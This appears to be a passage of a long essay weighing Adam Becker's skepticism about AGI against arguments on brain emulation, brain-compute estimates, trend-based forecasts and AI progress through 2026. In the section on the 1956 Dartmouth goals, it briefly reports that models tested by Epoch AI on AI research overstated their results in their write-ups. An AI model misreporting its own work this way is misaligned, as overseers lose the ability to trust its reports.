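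They could still say that only a creature with its own needs can judge what is worth doing. This might matter if we wanted an artificial animal. But an employee can find an ingenious way to reach a goal her boss has set, and most definitions of AGI require no more than that. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture also contains a new construction that serves a goal people set, though finding a new construction in mathematics isn't the same as coping with a leaking roof.

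The deeper disagreement is about whether the physical laws that govern an organism are computable. If they are, a detailed enough simulation of the organism would find new uses for things whenever the organism would. To rule this out, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman have to show that some of what organisms do is uncomputable, and their screwdriver example doesn't show that.

### Three different claims

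The claim that no computer can match the human mind covers every possible program, including a perfect simulation of a brain. Lucas, Penrose, and Roli and his colleagues argue for it, but none of them has identified anything that people demonstrably do and no program could do. Landgrebe and Smith also say that no machine will ever have general intelligence. But they concede that a brain's behavior would be computable if we had the right model, so they are really arguing that we will never have that model.

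Van Rooij and colleagues tried to prove that no learning method can produce a program that matches the human mind. This is weaker than claiming that no computer can match it, because somebody could still write such a program by hand or copy it from a brain. It would still be a serious problem for today's AI companies, which rely on learning. Completing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behavior.

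"Current methods do not" is a claim about particular systems, so we can test it by experiment, and a new model could make it false. An AI's failure to learn from last month's mistakes is evidence for this claim, but not for the other two.

Becker's doubts about AGI arriving soon require only evidence that current methods fall short and a reason to think better ones are a long way off.

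## Does AGI depend on the brain being a computer?

If human thinking is computation, a powerful enough computer could presumably do it too. So the claim that the brain is a computer, if true, would be a good reason to think that AGI is possible. But AGI could be possible even if the claim is false, because a machine might achieve general intelligence in a different way from the brain. To show that AGI *assumes* that the brain is a computer, a critic would have to show that no machine could have general intelligence unless brains compute.

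Most definitions of AGI describe what a system must be able to do and leave open how it does it, so it is difficult to argue that the concept depends on the brain being a computer.

### Planes and birds

Today's language models use neural networks that descend from McCulloch and Pitts's simplified neurons, but developers train them to predict text, not to match measurements of real neurons. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Becker writes that artificial neural networks resemble a brain about as much as "a raincloud emoji" resembles a nor'easter. If he is right, the success of these networks can't depend much on a correct theory of the brain.

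Aircraft are the usual comparison. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, but the planes that worked had engines and fixed wings instead of flapping ones. Aviation doesn't assume that birds work like planes, so proving that birds don't have propellers wouldn't undermine it.

The comparison with planes is limited because a plane only has to fly, whereas most definitions of AGI require a large part of the range of human mental abilities. That is more like building a machine that does everything a bird does, including perching on twigs, catching insects and raising chicks, which no engineer has done.

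Engineers also have a theory of lift that applies to both birds and planes, so they can explain why a wing doesn't need feathers. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told the Poggio Lab that AI today is like the steam engine before physicists understood the statistics of heat. Without a theory of intelligence, we can't say in advance which features of the brain an AI needs.

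LLMs also draw on brains indirectly, because people wrote most of the text they are trained on. In *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?* available online from Antikythera, Agüera y Arcas calls such models "compressed distillations" of humanity's collective intelligence. So AI companies have relied on a huge amount of material produced by people, without needing to know how brains work.

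### Chalmers's emulation argument

Some arguments for AGI do mention brains. The best known comes from Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. The obstacles he allows for include disasters and a decision not to build it. Becker says that AGI is "a long, long way off", and he and Chalmers could both be right.

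The first premise is much weaker than the similar-sounding claim that the brain is a computer. For Chalmers, a machine is a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Hearts and steam engines are both machines in this sense. Rodney Brooks, whom Becker quotes to argue against comparing the brain to a computer, firmly believes that the brain is a machine. To reject the premise, you would probably have to believe that something nonphysical, such as a soul, affects what the brain does. Chalmers is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this kind.

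The second premise is the most doubtful. Chalmers supports it by arguing that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as we like, and that science keeps getting better at simulating biological machines. But even if an ideal computer could simulate a brain, we might never have a big enough computer or detailed enough measurements. Becker's points about brain scans and the chemistry inside neurons are good objections to this premise, and so is the failure to simulate a worm with 302 neurons.

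The third premise depends on what counts as intelligence. Searle and the philosopher Ned Block argued that a perfect imitation of a person might have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but for this argument he defines intelligence by behavior. He says a system that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was "truly" intelligent.

Chalmers also points out that an artificial intelligence doesn't have to be a computer. If Penrose is right that thinking depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, engineers might build a device that uses them. So even a proof that brains don't compute wouldn't rule out AGI, though it would be a bigger problem for today's AI companies, which have invested in ordinary chips.

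A simpler argument is that brains are made of matter and are intelligent, so matter can be intelligent. Chalmers develops this into an argument from evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. People have foresight, so we should be able to produce it faster. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of how brains work, but we can't infer much from it about how hard the job is. Evolution may have needed enormous luck, and our own existence doesn't rule this out, because intelligent observers exist only where intelligence evolved.

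### Can a computer simulate any physical system?

Chalmers's second premise relies on the bold physical Church–Turing thesis. Copeland and Shagrir's version, in *Physical Computability Theses*, is that a universal Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any specified accuracy. They base it on proposals that the physicists Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch made in 1985.

People often confuse this with the original Church–Turing thesis of 1936. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, the original thesis is that a Turing machine can do any calculation a person can do by rote with pencil and paper, and it implies nothing about the limits of physics. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, criticizes writers who infer from it that the brain must compute, or that a computer must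 be able to simulate the brain.

The physical thesis doesn't imply that the brain is a computer either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* distinguishes two senses of "simulate". One computer can simulate another by running the same computation, as a laptop does when it runs a program written for an old games console. A computer can also simulate something by calculating approximately how it will change, as in a weather forecast. The physical thesis needs only the second sense, and it applies to planets and digestion as much as to brains. Piccinini therefore thinks the thesis doesn't help explain what is special about minds.

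Also, even if brains compute in an ordinary way, it doesn't follow that a Turing machine could simulate every physical process. Some exotic process elsewhere, perhaps near a black hole, might be an exception.

Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody knows whether the physical thesis is true. It is false, for example, if nature can produce an infinite, truly random sequence of digits, because no program can generate one. But this hardly matters for AGI. If a brain's behavior is partly random, a program could use numbers that only look random, or random numbers from a physical source, and there is no obvious reason it would be less capable than the brain.

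Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards raised another challenge in 1981 by showing that the wave equation has uncomputable solutions for some starting conditions that a computer can describe. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky replied that those conditions are too contrived to expect in nature, and that physicists never measure more than a few decimal places.

Even a system that a computer can simulate may be impossible to predict. Copeland and Shagrir describe an imaginary particle that bounces between mirrors inside a square. Any error in measuring its starting position doubles with each round, so to predict where it will be after k rounds, even to within half the width of the square, you need to know its starting position to an accuracy of

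2^(−(k + 1))

For 50 rounds, that is about one part in 2 quadrillion. If brains are similarly sensitive, no emulation could predict what a particular person will say months from now. But Chalmers asks only for approximately the same patterns of behavior. A weather model can produce realistic storms even if it gets their dates wrong, and an AI can be good at law without predicting what any particular lawyer will say.

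So the emulation argument requires only that a computer can simulate brains, for a limited time, closely enough to preserve their abilities, which is a weaker claim than the full thesis. Even Searle, who denies that the brain is a computer in any interesting sense, considers it obvious that a computer could simulate a brain.

### Who does need the brain to be a computer?

Becker's criticism is much more damaging to some of his opponents than to others:

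| Claim | What it requires | Must the brain compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Training can produce AGI | some program has the abilities, and training can find it | no |
| Emulating a brain would produce AGI | a computer can simulate a brain closely enough, and we can get the data | no |
| You could live on as an upload | the simulation would also be conscious, and would be you | probably |
| LLMs are intelligent because they do what brains do | brains and LLMs carry out the same kind of computation | yes |

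Discussing uploads in a Rolling Stone interview that Becker quotes, Kurzweil said that "a person is a software program" and that we die with our hardware because we have no backup. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two ways to upload a mind: replace parts of the brain gradually, or scan it and load the result into a computer. Either might work if a person is a program. Otherwise, a simulated brain might have no experiences, just as a simulated storm has no rain, though it could still do tasks such as preparing a tax return.

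Uploading also demands more accuracy than building an AI to do office work, because the AI doesn't have to reproduce human sensations. The neurobiologist Michael Hendricks told Becker that even a small mismatch between the signals from your eyes and ears feels awful, as in seasickness. He fears that researchers who came close to simulating a conscious brain would create thousands or millions of beings that suffered horribly before someone switched them off.

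Agüera y Arcas holds that brains compute, and he uses the idea to interpret LLMs. In his view, intelligence is prediction, and it doesn't depend on what the predictor is made of. A brain predicts what will happen next and how different actions would change it, and a language model predicts the next piece of text. If brains turned out not to compute, he would have to give up much of this theory.

But he supports his claim that AGI already exists with a separate argument. *Evolutionary Transition* argues that AI became general when developers trained language models on text without a specific task in mind and people began to converse with them. Such a model can attempt any task you can describe, even if it does it badly. He compares this change to the switch from special-purpose calculating machines to ENIAC, after which computers became vastly more powerful but not more general.

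This argument is about what the models can do, so it doesn't depend on the brain being a computer. Its weakness is that it sets a very low bar for AGI. Agüera y Arcas says one could even argue that AGI dates to the 1940s, when the first machines that learned to predict sequences could do little more than follow a flashlight down a hallway. If those machines count as AGI, we learn almost nothing about a system's abilities from the label.

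His theory of the brain didn't lead him to expect LLMs either. He told the Poggio Lab that neither he nor anyone he knew thought next-word prediction would produce general intelligence when his team at Google was working on it for phone keyboards in 2015. He changed his mind in 2021 after conversations with LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, which could explain a joke and write short working programs that weren't in its training data.

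### Can ability and consciousness come apart?

What brains are matters much more if "human-level" includes consciousness, as it does when Becker says how far off AGI is. Whether a system can do a job and whether it has experiences seem to be different questions. Searle's example in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* is long division, which he and a machine can do by following the same steps to the same answer, though only he does it consciously.

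Searle makes a similar point about understanding with his best-known thought experiment, the Chinese Room. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. The answers are perfect, but the person doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Many philosophers reject that conclusion, but even if he is right, the room still answers the messages. He is therefore arguing against machine minds, and he takes for granted that a machine could have the ability to answer the messages.

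Some people deny that intelligence can be separated from consciousness so easily. Penrose thinks that mathematical insight depends on consciousness, so an unconscious computer could never fully match a mathematician, although the AI proofs of 2026 make that harder to believe. Agüera y Arcas thinks that consciousness arises when a creature that predicts what others are thinking applies the same skill to itself, which suggests that an AI with enough social ability would be conscious too. Chalmers believes that a copy of the brain's internal computational structure would be conscious, but he doesn't think that behavior alone guarantees consciousness. Nobody has a test that could settle which of these views is right.

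Whether thinking requires a body is also a separate question. If some kinds of thinking require one, a chatbot will never do them, but a robot might, whether or not the brain is a computer.

### Does Becker make AI depend on copying the brain?

David Wood, a futurist who campaigns for AI safety, accuses Becker of attacking a straw man. In *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, Wood (2025) says Becker's basic story is that superintelligence will require a complete understanding of the brain and a minutely detailed copy of it. Wood replies that developers now grow AI systems instead of designing them in detail. He argues that what matters is whether a system can observe, predict, plan and learn from the results, and he calls it "beside the point" whether the system thinks like a brain or is conscious.

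Becker concludes that AGI is far off if it requires something with the power of a human brain, along with some equivalent of the brain's connections to a body and the world. He doesn't say that AI requires a copy of the brain, and he grants that a different kind of machine might make the research easier. Attributing the plan to reverse-engineer the brain to Kurzweil doesn't misrepresent him, since he devoted a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* to it.

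But Wood has noticed a real gap in Becker's argument. Becker argues that if the brain is extremely powerful and chips have stopped improving, present computers can't emulate human-level intelligence. In the next sentence he says that building an AGI would therefore need "a fundamentally different approach". That follows only if an AGI has to match the brain's power, and he leaves that question open. He also quotes Chalmers's remark that every path to AI has proved surprisingly difficult, but leaves out the end of the same paragraph, where Chalmers says that the evidence still "distinctly favors" the view that AI will eventually be possible.

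Wood also objects to Becker's use of the g factor. He imagines a chimpanzee who reassures the others that humans are no threat because no single number sums up all the ways humans outperform chimps.

Chalmers showed how to state the argument for an intelligence explosion without assuming that general intelligence exists. Suppose some ability G, such as programming, lets a system build successors that are proportionately better at G. Suppose also that we can build a system that is better at G than we are, and that big enough gains in G always bring gains in another ability we care about, H. Then both G and H will keep growing unless something intervenes. This version doesn't refer to brains either, but we would have to check the link between G and H separately for each ability H. Chalmers thinks the link is more plausible for science than for happiness.

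## Do forecasts of AGI rest on comparing brains with computers?

Some of the best-known forecasts of AGI do rest on comparing brains with computers. The roboticist Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil both estimated how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does, then used the trend in computer prices to predict when people could afford one. This method assumes that a computer could do the brain's work and that hardware is the main thing missing, but it doesn't assume that the brain is a computer. Many newer forecasts extend trends in what AI can do, without comparing it with brains.

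### Moravec's retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the part of the nervous system that was easiest to compare with a machine. The retina, at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer that matched the retina would need

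100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

The last step is the weakest, because the rest of the brain may not work like the retina. Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the computing power he had estimated for a brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the comparison does little to confirm the estimate.

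Moravec's estimates rose over the years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in the early 1970s he compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits and got 10¹². In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by counting neurons and got 10¹³. He later scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be bigger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

His dates depended just as much on money. In 1974 he thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo program could build a powerful enough machine in about ten years. When no such project appeared, he based his dates on when a $10,000 computer would be powerful enough, and later on when a $1,000 one would be, which in 2004 he expected by about 2030. In 1998 he assumed that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are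 available".

### Counting spikes

A more common method is to count the signals that pass between neurons:

operations per second = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, worked through this calculation for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Some of the arguments came from Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Carlsmith measures computing power in FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations per second, and uses these ranges:

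| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 100 |
| **FLOP/s** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |

One operation is enough if a spike only raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, because a computer can do that with one addition. Allowing 100 operations leaves room for details such as how the signal rises and fades. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that the same range also covers learning, and that glia and other kinds of signal add comparatively little. But some artificial networks that imitate single neurons use 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell, or 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. Carlsmith gives these networks little weight. He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

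Kurzweil made a similar calculation with a much higher firing rate. He assumed that each of 10¹⁴ connections could act 200 times a second, which gives about 10¹⁶ operations per second. Carlsmith considers such rates too high because spikes use energy. According to one estimate he cites, an average of only 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Kurzweil also got a lower figure, 10¹⁴ operations per second, by scaling up from a model of part of the hearing system, much as Moravec had done with the retina. To simulate a particular person's personality, he allowed 1,000 calculations per signal, which raised the total to 10¹⁹.

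In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked what it would take to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. Carlsmith reports their main figures and notes that participants in a workshop mostly expected the necessary level to be between spiking neurons and the chemistry of metabolism.

| Estimate | What the computer has to do | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | match the brain's abilities | 10¹⁴ |
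| Kurzweil, 2005 | match the function of every brain region | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | simulate a particular personality | 10¹⁹ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | emulate a network of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | emulate the brain's metabolism too | 10²⁵ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | emulate individual molecules | 10⁴³ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | match the brain's abilities | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

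The estimates differ so much mainly because they are for different things. You would need an enormous computer to simulate every molecule in a pocket calculator, but not to add 2 and 3. Becker's figure of ten million times Kurzweil's upper bound comes to about 10²⁶, which is in the range for simulating the brain's chemistry. This is a fair objection to Kurzweil's plan to upload people, but much weaker evidence about how much computing power an AI needs to do a person's job.

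Physics gives another reason to doubt that the brain's abilities depend on so many operations. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. Sandberg calculated in 2016 that this limits the brain to erasing roughly 10²² bits per second. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, but several experts he consulted were confident in it.

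Carlsmith's estimate doesn't assume that the brain performs anything like arithmetic. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you can study is made of steel. You can work out how many bricks would do the job of the steel, even though the steel bridge contains none. That many bricks would be enough, but a cleverer design might need fewer.

### Hardware wasn't enough

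By Carlsmith's best guess, computers in 2020 were already powerful enough to match the brain. A chip that cost about $10,000 could do 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which was Moravec's estimate for the whole brain, and the Fugaku supercomputer could do 4 × 10¹⁷. Nobody claimed either was AGI. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* had pointed out that if hardware were all we needed, AI should replace well-paid people once hardware as powerful as the brain cost about $100 an hour. That didn't happen, so something besides hardware was missing.

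Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient", as quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, and expected brain scans to reveal the software. Noninvasive scans hardly improved, as Becker says, but Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report substantial progress since 2008 in recording brain activity, mapping brain structure and building emulations. Today's leading AI systems, however, got their software from training rather than from brain scans.

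Training takes far more computation than running the finished system. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a network uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify an image but took about 10¹⁹ to train. His colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore asked when someone could afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. She announced her report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020).

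Cotra used several "biological anchors" to estimate how much computation the training would take. The simplest is a human childhood and early adulthood. A brain that does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds, gets through

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

Cotra's highest anchor is the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, which she put at about 10⁴¹. Most of the anchors in between combine brain size with evidence about how much training artificial networks need. Epoch AI explains that Cotra divided 90% of her confidence among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. She then estimated how quickly computing would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and developers' spending would grow.

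The blogger Scott Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors*, reports that this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031. Her median was about 2052, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040, according to the AI Prophecy Index.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that no such calculation can work. He pointed out that the brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when we can supply a computer with 20 watts. A machine that thinks differently from a brain may need a very different amount of energy or computation. He was arguing that we can't use the brain to predict when AGI will arrive, not that AGI was far away.

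Yudkowsky also mocked the method's record in an imaginary dialogue quoted in *Bio Anchors*. A defender of Cotra's report says its method would also have given a date of about 2050 if it had been used in earlier years. Yudkowsky answers that such estimates have never worked, and that two years before the end of the world somebody will publish another one putting AGI 30 years away. But if the defender is right, Cotra's method doesn't keep pushing the date later.

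Yudkowsky is right that the brain doesn't give us a date. Cotra's anchors range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹, so the forecast depends heavily on how much weight each one gets. But his comparison with watts isn't quite fair, because giving a computer more electricity doesn't improve its software, whereas models trained with more computation have generally become more capable. Researchers found the link between computation and capability in experiments on artificial networks, so a forecaster can use it without knowing anything about brains.

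### Becker's case against trend lines

Kurzweil, Moravec and Cotra all relied on computing getting cheaper. The most famous version of this trend is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, which he later changed to every two years, and that each transistor was getting cheaper.

The second trend has stopped. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer at Berkeley who sits on Intel's board, says in *Machines of Loving Grace* that the cost per transistor has risen in recent generations of chips. The number of transistors per chip is still rising, partly because manufacturers now stack them in layers. But the smallest transistors ever made are about 0.3 nanometers across, and a silicon atom is about 0.2 nanometers across, so transistors can't get much smaller.

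Moore's law also took more and more work to sustain. Economists at Stanford and MIT found that keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling at the same rate took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Becker rightly calls this diminishing returns, but a trend with diminishing returns can last for decades if someone keeps funding it. Over that period, research effort doubled roughly every ten years, while the number of transistors on a chip rose about two-million-fold.

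Most growth of this kind follows an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then flattens. Kurzweil expects a new technology to take over each time an old one flattens, but Becker gives a good example of such a sequence ending. Steam trains overtook horses around 1830, and then cars, planes and rockets each raised the human speed record. In 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour, and nobody had gone faster when Becker wrote his book.

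Becker also recalls that in 1960 researchers at the University of Illinois jokingly extended the trend in world population to predict that the population would become infinite on November 13, 2026. But growth was already slowing by 1964, and about eight billion people are alive today.

Kurzweil's longest trend, in which milestones from the origin of life to the computer come faster and faster, is the least convincing. Becker replies that we remember recent times much better than the distant past, so almost any list of milestones will cluster near the present. Kurzweil's list also omits gunpowder, the railroad and the germ theory of disease.

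These examples are a good reason not to extend a trend indefinitely, but a forecast of AGI may only require the trend to continue for a few more years.

### Money and better methods

AI developers could buy more chips instead of waiting for cheaper transistors. Moravec had doubted that anyone would devote a $20 million machine to AI, but by 2020 training one leading system could cost $100 million, according to analysts Carlsmith quotes. The income that pays for this has grown quickly too. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, expected in early 2025 that OpenAI would take in about $12 billion that year, roughly three times as much as the year before.

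Developers have also learned to do more with each chip. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Even at its fastest, Moore's law meant a doubling every two years, or only a 1.4-fold gain a year, so most of the fall must have other causes, such as better training methods. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop.

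This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks AI must stall because Moore's law has. It is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because we can infer from it how fast an ability gets cheaper once a model has it, but not when a model will first be able to do something new.

That leaves Becker's point that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess. How disappointing that is depends on the scale. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a gap of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett discuss how chess programs went from 1,200, the level of a middling club player, to 2,800, the level of a world champion. Erdil says this took roughly a 100,000-fold increase in computing and software efficiency combined, or five steps of tenfold each. That works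 out at 320 points a step:

10^(320 ÷ 400) ≈ 6

After each step, the new program should score about six points for every one its predecessor scores. Ratings rose linearly, but this was enough to take programs from amateur to champion level. Becker is right that such progress is expensive, and that it would slow down if spending stopped growing and methods stopped improving.

### Forecasts without brains

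Now that AI can do a lot of useful work, forecasters can extrapolate from the work itself. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then found the length of task that each AI model could complete half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The time until AI can handle longer tasks is then

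doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ current length)

Suppose the target is a month of work, or about 160 hours. Huxiu reported figures of 12 hours at a 50% success rate and 70 minutes at 80% for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026.

| Required success rate | Doublings needed | If each takes 7 months | If each takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7 | late 2028 | late 2027 |
| 80% | 7.1 | late 2030 | early 2029 |

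The calculation doesn't involve brains, but it depends on the trend continuing, so Becker's warning about exponentials applies here too. It also depends on success at tidy tasks with clear scoring carrying over to ordinary jobs, where instructions are vague and colleagues change their minds. The choice of success rate alone moves the date by one or two years.

Other forecasters focus on when AI will be able to do AI research. It could then speed up its own development, and forecasts based on past trends would be too late. The speedup depends on how much work is left for people. If AI did 80% of a project instantly and the other 20% took as long as before, research would go five times as fast. Experiments also take time and chips, however clever the researcher is.

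Erdil and Barnett looked at the economy instead, and their disagreement in early 2025 shows how much such forecasts depend on judgment. Erdil expected AI that could do any remote job in about 30 years. He thought it would take about 35 years for economic growth to exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row, while Barnett thought it would take 10 to 15. Barnett thought Amodei's timelines might be about a third as long as his own.

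Erdil had already shortened his forecast for remote work from 40 years, mainly because the income of AI companies had grown faster than he expected. Barnett asked whether someone who keeps revising in the same direction should make the whole revision at once. Erdil replied that he hadn't revised often enough to be sure there was a pattern. He also thought that people were too impressed by AI's progress in mathematics, because the economy needs many things that mathematics can't supply. He cared more about whether AI could carry out a plan and adapt when something went wrong, and he saw much slower progress there. At the time, Anthropic's Claude had needed about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game.

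That evidence is now out of date. Astra can work out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need, at least in OpenAI's own harness. Erdil's argument that one brilliant ability isn't enough to transform an economy still holds, but the weakness he pointed to has shrunk much faster than a 30-year forecast would imply.

The brain still comes up in these discussions. When Barnett imagined an AI as good as people at everything, he supposed it might need about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run, which is close to Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. But he used the number to consider what such an AI would cost to run, and his forecast dates didn't depend on it.

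### One survey, two dates

Forecasts also depend on what people are asked. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. For the full automation of labor, meaning machines that could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, the median date was 2116, as Aguilera Briones reports.

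An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines could do every task a nurse does, they could do a nurse's job. The two dates should therefore be about the same. Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap, because both questions were about what machines could do, not whether employers would adopt them. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of tests and puzzles, while "every occupation" makes them think of work like calming a frightened patient. The researchers' answers depended on the wording, so they can't have had a settled view of when machines would match people.

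Becker's claim that AGI is "a long, long way off" is hard to compare with either date. He didn't say how many years he meant, and he claimed this only if human-level intelligence and consciousness require something as powerful as the brain.

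## How do skeptics' claims about AI's limits stand at the end of 2026?

Becker and other skeptics have made many claims about what AI can't do, and some are now old enough to check. *AI prediction case study 1*, an essay about the first AI forecasts, recommends relying on what forecasters wrote at the time, since people remember their predictions as better than they were. It also recommends judging predictions by what anyone could have known then. A harder problem than faulty memory is that many of the skeptics' claims have no date or depend on a vague word like "meaningful".

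### The 1956 list

In 1956 researchers met at Dartmouth College to work on what their organizer, John McCarthy, called "artificial intelligence". They wanted to find out how machines could use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Becker writes that seventy years later no program can do all of these things. He told Hendrix that he made his final edits a few days before the US election of November 2024.

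The first three items would be hard to deny now. Language models use language, and GPT-6 Astra works out the rules of games it has never seen, which takes some ability to form concepts. AI has also solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

Whether Becker is right about the fourth item depends on what "improve themselves" means. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that got better by playing against itself, and today's models also improve by practicing during training. If that counts, Becker's statement is false. He may still be right if the phrase means inventing better ways of building AI.

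Epoch AI tested that ability in October 2026, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so they weren't really inventing anything.

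This covers one task and a few models, so it can't settle whether AI will speed up its own development. But it is evidence against the claim that AI can already do this research alone.

### The winter that didn't come

AI has been through several "AI winters", which Becker describes as periods when progress stagnates for years or decades. He quotes Rodney Brooks, who warned in 2024 that there "may be yet another AI winter" soon, perhaps along with a winter for the whole tech industry.

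The state of the art has advanced since then. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* (2026) lists the first scores on that set of expert questions, from early 2025: 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for OpenAI's o1. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools. The early scores were low partly because the exam's makers had rejected any question that the leading models of the time could answer, but this can't explain the rise since.

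Brooks wrote "may", so his forecast can't be strictly false. Investors could also lose patience while the models continue to improve, which would be a different kind of AI winter. But if "just around the corner" meant within two years, the winter Becker describes didn't arrive.

The University of Sydney's January 2026 article had a headline that was out of date before the end of the year, but its practical advice has lasted better. The article warns that a model could do very well on the exam and still struggle with the work you need done, since mathematics makes up 41% of the questions.

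Becker also said in StarTalk's *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker* that current AI can't drive a car without human supervision, and that people remotely supervise San Francisco's driverless taxis and intervene "pretty frequently". Waymo, which runs those taxis, has staff who can advise a car in confusing situations, but they don't constantly supervise every trip. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have. California barred the cars from freeways that November after several drove into a construction closure. Becker was right that the cars sometimes need help, but it is no longer a good description of them to say they can't drive without supervision.

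### Can a language model have a new idea?

Gary Marcus called language models "deeply flawed imitators" in a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025, according to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI*. If he meant that they can only produce variations on their training data, the proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 are evidence against his claim.

Three other results from 2026 do too. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs in a set of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder reported in May that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

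The second result came in July, when Anthropic's Fable helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about formulas that turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. According to the conjecture, if a certain quantity calculated from such a formula is the same nonzero number everywhere, a second formula of the same kind can undo the first. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check, but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

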